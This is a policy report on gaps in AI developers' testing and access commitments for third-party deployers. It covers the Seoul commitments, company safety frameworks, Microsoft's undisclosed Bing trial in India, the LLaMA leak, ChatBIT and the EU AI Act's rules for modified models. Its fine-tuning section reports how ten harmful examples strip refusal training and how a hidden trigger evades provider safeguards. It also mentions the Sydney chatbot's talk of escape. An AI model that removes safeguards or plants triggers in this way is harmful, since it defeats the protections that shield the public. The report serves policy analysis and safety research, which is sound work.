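# How AI capabilities reach third-party deployers outside a developer's evaluation commitments

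## What a developer's commitments cover, and where they stop

Since 2023, companies that train advanced AI models have promised to test them for dangerous capabilities and to limit who may use them. They worry most about models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, help with large cyberattacks, or automate AI research itself. Companies made the first of these promises voluntarily, and laws in California and the European Union now require some of them. A promise normally binds the company that made it, and covers the models that company trained and the customers it serves.

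Other parties, often in other countries, can obtain the same or similar capabilities by downloading a published model and running or altering it, buying access through an intermediary, or training a new model on the original model's answers. A coverage gap exists when a capability is in use but no commitment to test the model or restrict access applies to the party using it. Whether a gap exists often depends on wording, such as what a company counts as its own model and what it counts as a release.

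### Who makes, hosts, alters and uses a model

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and makes the original commitments about it. Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

Many developers of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers or those of a cloud hosting partner. Customers get API access, meaning they send requests over the internet and get answers back without ever receiving the weights. The provider can log requests, block some of them and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, gives up those powers over every downloaded copy.

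Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, changes the model's weights. Filters and monitoring are separate software that the provider runs. A person who copies the weights therefore doesn't get that software and can try to train the refusals away. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing weights may enable "the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

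Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's records or answers to questions the model used to refuse. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can do this with enough of the other model's outputs, without a copy of its weights.

A third-party deployer is any person or organization, other than a model's developer, that runs the model or a derivative of it, or offers either to users. The term covers both a cloud company with a detailed contract and a student who has downloaded a model. A firm can be both a developer and a third-party deployer. Microsoft, for example, trains its own models and hosts models that OpenAI has trained.

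### What developers have promised

An evaluation commitment is a promise or legal duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities and to act on the result. An access commitment covers who may use a model, where, and with what safeguards.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, have the widest membership of any evaluation commitments. Sixteen organisations agreed to them at the summit, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promises to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them,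 set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a framework explaining how it will stay below them. If no mitigation can keep a risk below the threshold, the signatory promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The company frameworks put this into practice, but their promises differ considerably. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company then committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit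 to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now firmly commits to delaying a model only if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. It adds that it may pause in other circumstances too.

OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold of capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The two documents set different thresholds for severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of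 billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Developers mostly set out their access commitments separately, in their terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic list the countries and territories where they offer their services, and customers agree to those limits when they open an account. Some terms also set limits based on who owns the customer. Because these terms are contracts, they bind only people who accepted them, which excludes anyone who never opened an account.

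### Four conditions for coverage

A commitment covers a use of a model only if it applies to the model, the party, the act and the place involved. If it leaves out any one of these, the use is not covered, however strict the commitment is about the others.

The commitments differ in which models they cover. The Seoul signatories confined their promises to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Each time a stronger model appears, older ones fall outside this definition, although they remain as useful to an attacker as before. A signatory that releases a model well behind the frontier without testing it does not break its Seoul commitments. Google applies its framework to models whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", and has the option of checking others. OpenAI's governance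 framework takes its criteria from statute, including thresholds for the amount of computing used in training. A smaller model distilled from a large one may fall under such a threshold and still inherit some of what made the large one dangerous. Anthropic has the simplest rule for released models, since its periodic risk reports cover all the models it has publicly deployed.

The frameworks cover only the developers that adopt them. Anthropic limits its risk reports to "Anthropic's models and actions", and OpenAI applies its governance framework to covered models "that OpenAI has deployed externally" and to some internal use. A hosting company that downloads a signatory's open-weight model and sells access to it has made no commitments under these documents, though it may have signed its own.

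The frameworks mention third parties as people who might misuse a model. The Seoul signatories undertook to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", and Google defines misuse risk to include threat actors who use deployed or stolen models. If the developer has already tested what a hostile user could do with a model, a second test by each deployer may add little as long as the model stays as the developer built it. A second test is more useful when a deployer later adds tools or training. Google tries to allow for such changes by adding software tools and extra computing during its evaluations, to approximate the systems others will build. OpenAI treats the capabilities it finds in one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. That is a reason to test again when circumstances change, but the frameworks don't assign that job to anyone outside the company.

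The commitments are most specific about which acts of release require an assessment. Google does a full assessment before the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningfully greater capabilities and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable. The act of release is then outside the framework even though the model, the party and the place are all covered. Anthropic publishes full risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release, but it promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

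A developer's security commitments end when it publishes a model's weights. The Seoul signatories agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", which excludes weights that a developer has chosen to release. Google's framework allows open release even of a model that has passed one of its danger thresholds, if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. After release, there is nothing left to secure, and whatever people later do with the downloaded weights does not count as a deployment by Google.

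Geographic limits come mainly from contracts and laws, not from the safety frameworks. Anthropic's policy contains no list of countries and covers a publicly deployed model wherever the customer is. The terms of service restrict which countries are served, and legal duties, including the newer ones on those who modify models, have their own territorial limits. A company that meets a European duty for the service it sells in Europe may have no such duty for the same service in a country without such a law. The Seoul text also treats governments differently by country. Signatories promise to share more detailed information with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments", and define a home government as that of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. A government does not qualify just because people in its country use the model.

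### Five routes around the commitments

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without an account. The developer may have tested the model carefully beforehand, but can no longer see what users do with it or revoke a user's access.

Deployers who have the weights, or who use a fine-tuning service sold by some providers, can also change how the model behaves. The modified model may refuse fewer requests or be capable of more than the one the developer tested.

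When users reach a model through an intermediary, its weights stay where they are. A reseller, cloud company or subsidiary holds the account and passes the service on, so the developer may not know who is using the model or from which country.

A rival can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them. The new weights belong to the rival, and any tests depend on the rival's promises. (Anthropic's policy touched on this route early: in October 2024 the company removed protection against distillation attacks from the security standard for its less capable models, on the ground that those models had not reached dangerous thresholds.)

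A company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them in someone else's data centre, often abroad. It can train or run a model there, and the owner of the chips may have made no commitments about what the model can do.

These routes also affect the models that commitments do cover. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers what other publicly available models can do. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's model is similarly capable and has few mitigations. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but if the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The reasoning is sound for one company looking at one release, but across the industry it means that an untested model in wide circulation can lower the standard for releasing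 tested ones. Both companies concede the underlying problem. Google writes that its recommended security levels will work only "if the entire frontier AI field applies them".

### Microsoft's trial in India

An episode from 2022 shows how the four conditions work when the developer and the deployer are close partners. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and put OpenAI's models into its own products. In 2021 the two companies set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described the board in a submission to the UK government, which AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) dates to 26 October 2023. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review of models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft said GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was among the models that had gone through this review.

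In November 2022, almost a year before that submission, Microsoft tested a chatbot for its Bing search engine on the public in India under the code name Sydney. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that users there were already complaining about its behaviour. Few people outside India noticed until February 2023, when the chatbot launched more widely and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which it produced declarations of love and talk of escape. Fortune (2023) then reported that Indian users seemed to have met the same chatbot months earlier, and Semafor noted that Microsoft had not at first disclosed the Indian test. This coverage established that the test took place, but not which model Microsoft had used.

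That question came up again in 2024, around the time of *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024), which described current and former employees' calls for more transparency from AI companies and protection for whistle-blowers. The allegation was that the Indian trial had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the joint board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told the New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved. Microsoft later reversed itself and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet that summarised an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker's article appeared, but that timing is uncertain because it rests on a second-hand summary.

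According to the same summary, OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead without clearance, and OpenAI's leadership was unaware of the deployment at the time. The first and last claims seem to conflict, but perhaps some staff knew and the directors did not. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, reportedly learned of the trial informally after a board meeting in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the matter as "kind of completely ignored". The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, treats the New Yorker's account as confirming the older story.

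If these reports are right, the joint board's rule covered the trial. The model was an early form of one that the board did review, and Microsoft was a party to the arrangement. The published description of the rule has no territorial limit, so it applied in India. There is some room for dispute over whether the trial counted as deployment, because a company might call a limited trial an experiment rather than a release. But members of the public were using the model through another company's search engine, and it is hard to see what "downstream deployment" would mean if it excluded that. The failure was therefore a breach of the commitment, which better scope clauses would not have prevented. Someone would have needed the power to stop the trial, or at least a duty to report it, and the rule was a private arrangement that outsiders could not check in 2022.

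Without the joint board, a promise by OpenAI about its own deployments would not clearly have covered a trial that Microsoft ran on its own product. The frameworks of 2026 only partly solve this problem. Under OpenAI's governance framework, coverage of a similar trial would depend on whether giving Microsoft the model counts as external deployment by OpenAI. Google's definition is clearer. External deployment includes any release "to entities outside of Google", so handing a model to a hosting partner would require an assessment before the partner did anything with it. But Google's exception for low-risk releases includes small, private releases restricted to particular organisations. A partner could receive a model under this exception and then release it to the public. Its contract with Google would determine whether that was allowed.

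Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, reviews major contracts, "e.g., deployment partnerships", for consistency with the policy. Anthropic could use this review to write testing or approval duties into an agreement with a cloud company, but the policy does not list duties that every such agreement must contain.

Microsoft and OpenAI both signed the Seoul commitments, so each has promised to assess "their" frontier models and systems before deployment. The text leaves the signatories to decide whether a model that OpenAI trained becomes one of Microsoft's when it runs inside Bing. A chatbot built into a search engine is at least arguably a Microsoft system, and if it is, Microsoft would have to assess it before a trial in any country. The American government, as Microsoft's home government, would be entitled to ask for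 the details, even if every user in the trial lived in India.

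## 2023–2024: published weights and cheap fine-tuning

Microsoft had an agreement with OpenAI when it tested its chatbot in India, but someone who downloads a model's weights may have no dealings with the developer. In February 2023, Meta, Facebook's owner, announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. In March, according to CyberScoop, a download link appeared on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly by torrent. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

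Meta's approval process, an access commitment, worked only while the approved researchers kept the weights to themselves. After the leak, it mainly held back people who chose to respect it. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the time, gave the example of a Stanford team that had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions but withheld its own weights while it discussed the matter with Meta.

Later in 2023 Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, to the public under a licence. Deliberate publication has much the same practical effect as a leak. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that the developer loses oversight of users and has no reliable way to withdraw the weights. Hugging Face, a website where developers post models for download, can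 take a model down, but people who already have copies can keep sharing them. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system designed to prevent any one party from controlling distribution. However, NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests have a better chance of working.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. It can release a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. By contrast, if OpenAI finds that a hosted model gives dangerous help, it can change the model for every customer at once.

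The licence is the developer's remaining means of control. Some licences forbid particular uses and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same terms, though NTIA concedes that these terms can be hard to enforce. To enforce them, the developer has to learn of a breach and then find a court with power over the user. It may be unable to do either if the user is abroad and runs the model on private machines.

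### Why refusals come off easily

A language model acquires most of its knowledge and skill in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of what the model learned about chemistry or programming in the weights. Later fine-tuning adjusts those same weights, so anyone who wants to remove the refusals only has to change the responses back, without teaching the model the chemistry again.

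Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little fine-tuning it took to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. They tested two models with such training. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid OpenAI service without receiving the weights. The other was a downloadable version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The researchers collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5, before and after fine-tuning.

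| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no harmful content, written to make the model obedient (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

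Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The fine-tuned models remained competent at ordinary tasks and did slightly better than the originals on a few.

The Alpaca and Dolly results matter most for businesses that mean no harm. A company that fine-tunes a model into a school tutor can weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and would have little reason to test for this if it trusted the original developer's work. Qi and colleagues argued that such a company should invest as much in safety as the developer did. They also thought it unclear whether anyone would be liable under the law of the time if a fine-tuned model caused harm, because the fine-tuning might break the causal link to the original developer.

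These are results from 2023 and say little about the refusal rates of current models. Both models are long out of date, and the researchers told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing, so the company may have closed some of the openings. The scoring was also limited. It measured whether a model produced prohibited text, without establishing whether anyone could have done damage with it. (Later tests of deliberately altered models looked at more serious harms.)

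The experiments showed that a hosting provider can do much more to limit harmful fine-tuning than a publisher of open weights can. When the researchers mixed 100 safety examples into the training data for the 100-example attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. A provider can require every customer to accept such a mixture and can test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. A determined customer may still get past these safeguards. The researchers trained one version that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the standard test questions, but to 63.3% when the questions contained a hidden trigger. Users who download a model's weights control the training themselves, so no provider can impose these safeguards.

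### What a test at release misses

Users can add capabilities to a model as well as remove its refusals. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed what it called post-training enhancements. Some involve fine-tuning, for instance to teach a model to use a web browser. Others leave the weights unchanged and alter the instructions, or add software that generates many answers and picks the best.

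Benchmarks use different scales, so the researchers converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with compute *C*, and an enhancement raises its score on a benchmark from *p* to *p\**. If training a model to score *p\** without the enhancement would have taken compute *C′*, the gain is *C′/C*. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would have.

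Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, shows how the estimates work. Its developers fine-tuned it to use tools including a calculator and a search engine, which took about 0.1% as much computing as its original training. It then beat GPT-3, a much larger model, on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing to train as Toolformer, so they put Toolformer's gain on those benchmarks above 20.

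"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) measured each enhancement by how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the enhancements it surveyed had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute the paper put at around $50 million, those limits would be $500,000 and $5,000. Telling a model to reason step by step required no training and produced gains above 9 on many benchmarks, though each answer cost about ten times as much to compute. One method of checking 100 candidate solutions to mathematics problems had a gain above 26 but raised the running cost 200 times. Someone who needs a few good answers could afford that, even if a company with millions of customers could not.

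The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from papers by other researchers, who may have picked benchmarks that favored their own methods. A very high gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular benchmark. Many enhancements improved only a narrow skill, and Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining several for the same task. Developers already routinely used some of the techniques, such as training on human feedback, so a later user wouldn't gain from them again. The survey is better evidence for the general pattern that modest spending after training can produce improvements that would otherwise need much larger training runs.

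That pattern limits what developers can learn from a release test. They test the model with the techniques available that day, and users may find better ones a year later. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended that evaluators use the best available enhancements and still treat the result as a lower bound. They also suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the capability level that causes concern. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time.

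They thought a developer might need a smaller buffer if it watched how customers used the model and stopped risky enhancements as they appeared. A developer that publishes weights can't do this, so an open release needs a larger buffer than API access to the same model, to allow in advance for techniques that nobody has invented yet. Rules that apply only to large training runs don't cover these enhancements, which use too little computing power.

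### ChatBIT

Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reported in November that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model despite its licence's ban on military use. It described a paper from that June by six researchers at three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and called the resulting tool ChatBIT. It was intended to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions.

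Accounts differ on which Llama model they used. The Japan Times (2024) said Llama 2, while Mobile World Live referred to an early Llama 13B. The difference has some legal relevance because Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers but Llama 2 to the public. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* notes that the terms ruled out military use. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also played down the importance of a single outdated American model, given China's heavy investment in its own AI.

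ChatBIT's usefulness is doubtful. EM360Tech's *Chinese researchers used Meta Llama to develop AI model for military use* (2024) relayed the claim that it had outperformed other models that were nearly 90% as capable as OpenAI's. The 90% figure describes those other models, not ChatBIT. The researchers didn't explain how they had measured performance or say whether anyone was using the tool, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what such a small dataset could have achieved, given that developers train most large models on trillions of words or word fragments. She had an interest in saying so, but her point about scale is fair. Although the case is good evidence that a licence can fail, it does little to show that Llama gave the PLA a useful weapon.

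It came to light because the researchers published a paper. Had a laboratory done the same work in secret, Meta would not have known to object. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, noted that Meta's policy for Llama 3 had the same prohibition and was just as difficult to enforce. William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out. His reason extended beyond open weights, as he thought leading Chinese and American scientists worked together too much for the Chinese scientists to be excluded.

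### The case for publishing weights

People who publish weights, or rely on others who do, accept that they lose control but argue that the benefits are greater. One benefit is scrutiny. An outside researcher with the weights can test a model without asking the developer, and can repeat another team's experiment on exactly the same model years later. Qi and colleagues could control the whole training process with Llama 2, while OpenAI's service let them choose only how many times the model went through the data.

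Open weights also spread the ability to build AI beyond a handful of companies. A writer for Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to afford to train a leading model. They can instead adapt an open model to a local language or legal system. The writer also warns that if the United States ended open releases, these users would turn to Chinese models, and China's progress probably wouldn't slow. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours a mix of open and proprietary models so that tools for defending against attacks can spread widely.

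A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient or customer records to the developer. NTIA gave healthcare and finance as examples of fields where this matters. Pierre Stock, vice president of science at Mistral, which sells models, said in CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that regulated firms could also build cybersecurity defences suited to their own needs.

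Local copies also protect users from losing access. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers worldwide after a US export directive (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A business running a downloaded model would have kept working, because developers cannot recall published weights, the same property that worries critics.

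NTIA took up these arguments because President Biden's October 2023 executive order had asked for a study of open weights. The agency received 332 public comments. In its July 2024 report, it weighed marginal risk, the risk that publication adds beyond what closed models and other existing technologies already pose. Google similarly compares its own releases with rivals' models. NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, develop thresholds for action, and keep the option of restricting access later, which left developers free to publish in the meantime.

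### Monitoring and irreversibility

The main objection to this plan is that a government can't undo a dangerous release once it has permitted one, whereas if it delays a harmless release, users lose some months of benefit and the developer can still publish. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same point about the irreversibility of open-weight releases generally. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after a developer had built or released a model with the capability in question. A restriction imposed then would cover the next model but leave existing copies in circulation.

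As a partial answer, NTIA advised the government to measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones. A dangerous capability would normally appear in a closed model first, giving the government time to act before open models caught up. This is sensible as long as somebody tests the closed models properly and the interval is long enough to write a rule. By August 2026, according to CNN, experts thought open models were only months behind. The most popular ones came from China, where a US restriction on publishing would not bind the developers. Both points make the plan weaker than it was in 2024, but they don't weaken the privacy and competition arguments for open weights.

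The US government has so far kept to NTIA's position on restrictions. Biden's export rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, as *The open-weight paradox* notes. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release that excluded open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption extended to Chinese models. Open models could still face review later if their capabilities jumped, according to people cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). But a review prompted by a jump in a published model's capabilities would come after people had downloaded it. The exemption also fits poorly with the other half of NTIA's advice, to collect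 evidence, since testing open models before release would be an obvious way to do that.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad limits on open models, according to Lawfare. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* noted that many signatories had a commercial stake. It also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI, a later signatory, was privately lobbying with Anthropic for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices hurt them both. A contributor to Tech Policy Press argued that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks just as developers of closed models should. Those duties would apply before publication, while the developer still controls the weights.

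By November 2026 officials had become less concerned about the models American developers publish than about those American companies download. The administration was considering requiring firms to disclose their use of Chinese models but had not restricted the models themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House select committee on China. The report found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Its first recommendation was to build a competitive American alternative, which would mean publishing more weights.

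## 2024–2026: laws that reach modified models and foreign deployers

The US federal government has left published weights almost unregulated, but the European Union's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world once their models reach the EU market. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. California and New York have passed narrower laws on the largest models, and South Korea's AI law also applies to foreign companies. The European and American laws place most of their testing and reporting duties on whoever trained a model, fewer on people who alter it afterwards, and very few on people who only run it.

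### How the AI Act reaches outside the EU

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do a wide range of tasks. An AI system is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The provider of either is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses a system for more than private purposes, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

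The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2(1)(a)). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret "placing on the market" broadly, to include first offering a model in the EU through an API, a cloud service or a mobile app, or uploading its weights to a public site for download there. The supply must be part of a commercial activity but can be free of charge. A Chinese company that publishes weights for Europeans to download is therefore a provider under the Act. Article 54 requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market, although some open-source developers are exempt.

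Article 2(1)(c) extends the EU AI Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. It would cover an Indian firm that ranks job applicants for a German employer. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. The article doesn't mention intent, so it is uncertain whether the Act applies when output reaches the EU by accident. The provision concerns only systems, so it can impose duties on how the Indian firm screens applicants but doesn't require the firm to test the underlying model for dangerous capabilities.

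A model can also enter the EU inside another company's product. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a company in Brazil, which builds a translation app and sells it in France. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is. The American developer is the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the Brazilian company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's legal duties, even though it did not train the model. Developers' terms of service list the countries they serve, and a court may have to decide whether such a list is clear enough to shift those duties to a customer.

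The Act does not apply to use that stays entirely outside the EU. A company in Singapore can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and sell the result in Indonesia without any duty under the Act, as long as neither the model nor its output reaches the EU. Article 2 also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes (paragraph 3), models developed solely for scientific research (paragraph 6), and research and testing before a product goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions (paragraph 8). ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool built on Llama, would have been outside the Act because of both its purpose and where its makers intended to use it.

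Hosting companies have few duties under the model rules, even inside the EU. If a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider. The Act gives duties to importers and distributors, but the law firm Freshfields notes that these roles exist only for AI systems, not general-purpose models. A European cloud company that sells access to an unaltered Chinese model would probably have no duty to evaluate it, though the Commission cautions that such cases need individual assessment. If the company built its own chatbot on the model, it would become the provider of a system.

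### When a modifier becomes a provider

The duties depend on how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) were used to train the model. The Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Article 53). A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore to pose "systemic risk" (Article 51). Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack (Article 55).

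The Act itself doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. The European Commission filled this gap in its guidelines of 18 July 2025. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission compares the computing used for the modification, *M*, with the computing used to train the original model, *C*. The modifier becomes a provider if

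*M* > *C*/3.

Modifiers who don't know *C* and can't estimate it use a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because larger models take more computing to modify. Training on the same amount of new data takes roughly ten times as much computing if the model has ten times as many weights. A fixed threshold would therefore cover minor changes to large models but miss major changes to small ones.

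A modifier whose changes reach the threshold has to document only those changes and the data used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet all the duties in Article 55. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications might reach the threshold now, and described the rule as mainly meant for the future.

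The rule covers only modifications by someone who is neither the original provider nor acting on its behalf. If the original provider continues training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and the existing duties continue. Who counts as the modifier is less clear when a customer uses a paid fine-tuning service like OpenAI's. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would often point to the company running the service.

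### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company downloads it and fine-tunes it with 10^23 FLOP. The modification uses

10^23 ÷ (3 × 10^25) = 1/300, or about 0.3%

of the original computing. A third of the original would be 10^25 FLOP, so the company could use a hundred times as much before it became a provider.

Still, 10^23 FLOP is enough for a substantial amount of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or word fragment), so 10^23 FLOP could train a model with 400 billion weights on about 42 billion tokens. The Commission also normally starts to treat a new model as general-purpose at this amount. A company that used slightly more than this to train a small language model from scratch would probably be a provider, but a company that used it to alter one of the world's strongest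 models would not.

The fallback rule can reverse the result for bigger modifications. If the company used 5 × 10^24 FLOP and knew the original figure, its compute would be below the 10^25 threshold and it would have no provider duties. If it didn't know the figure and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^24 and it would be a provider. The same can happen with any original model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so modifiers have a reason to find out how much compute the developer used.

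The original developer still has to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its own model for as long as the model is in use. The European Commission justified the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. It can consider in general terms what fine-tuning might do, but it doesn't have the other company's data or the modified model.

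The Act's model rules don't require anyone to test whether the fine-tuned version can help with weapons or cyberattacks. If the company sells a product in Europe, it may have duties as a system provider, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The stricter duties for high-risk systems apply to uses such as hiring, and the EU has delayed them until at least December 2027. Outside Europe, the company has no duties under the Act.

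A series of modifications could produce a larger gap. Three companies in succession might each add a fifth of the original computing, for a total of more than half. The guidelines do not explain how to count successive changes by different companies. If each company counted only its own work, none would become a provider.

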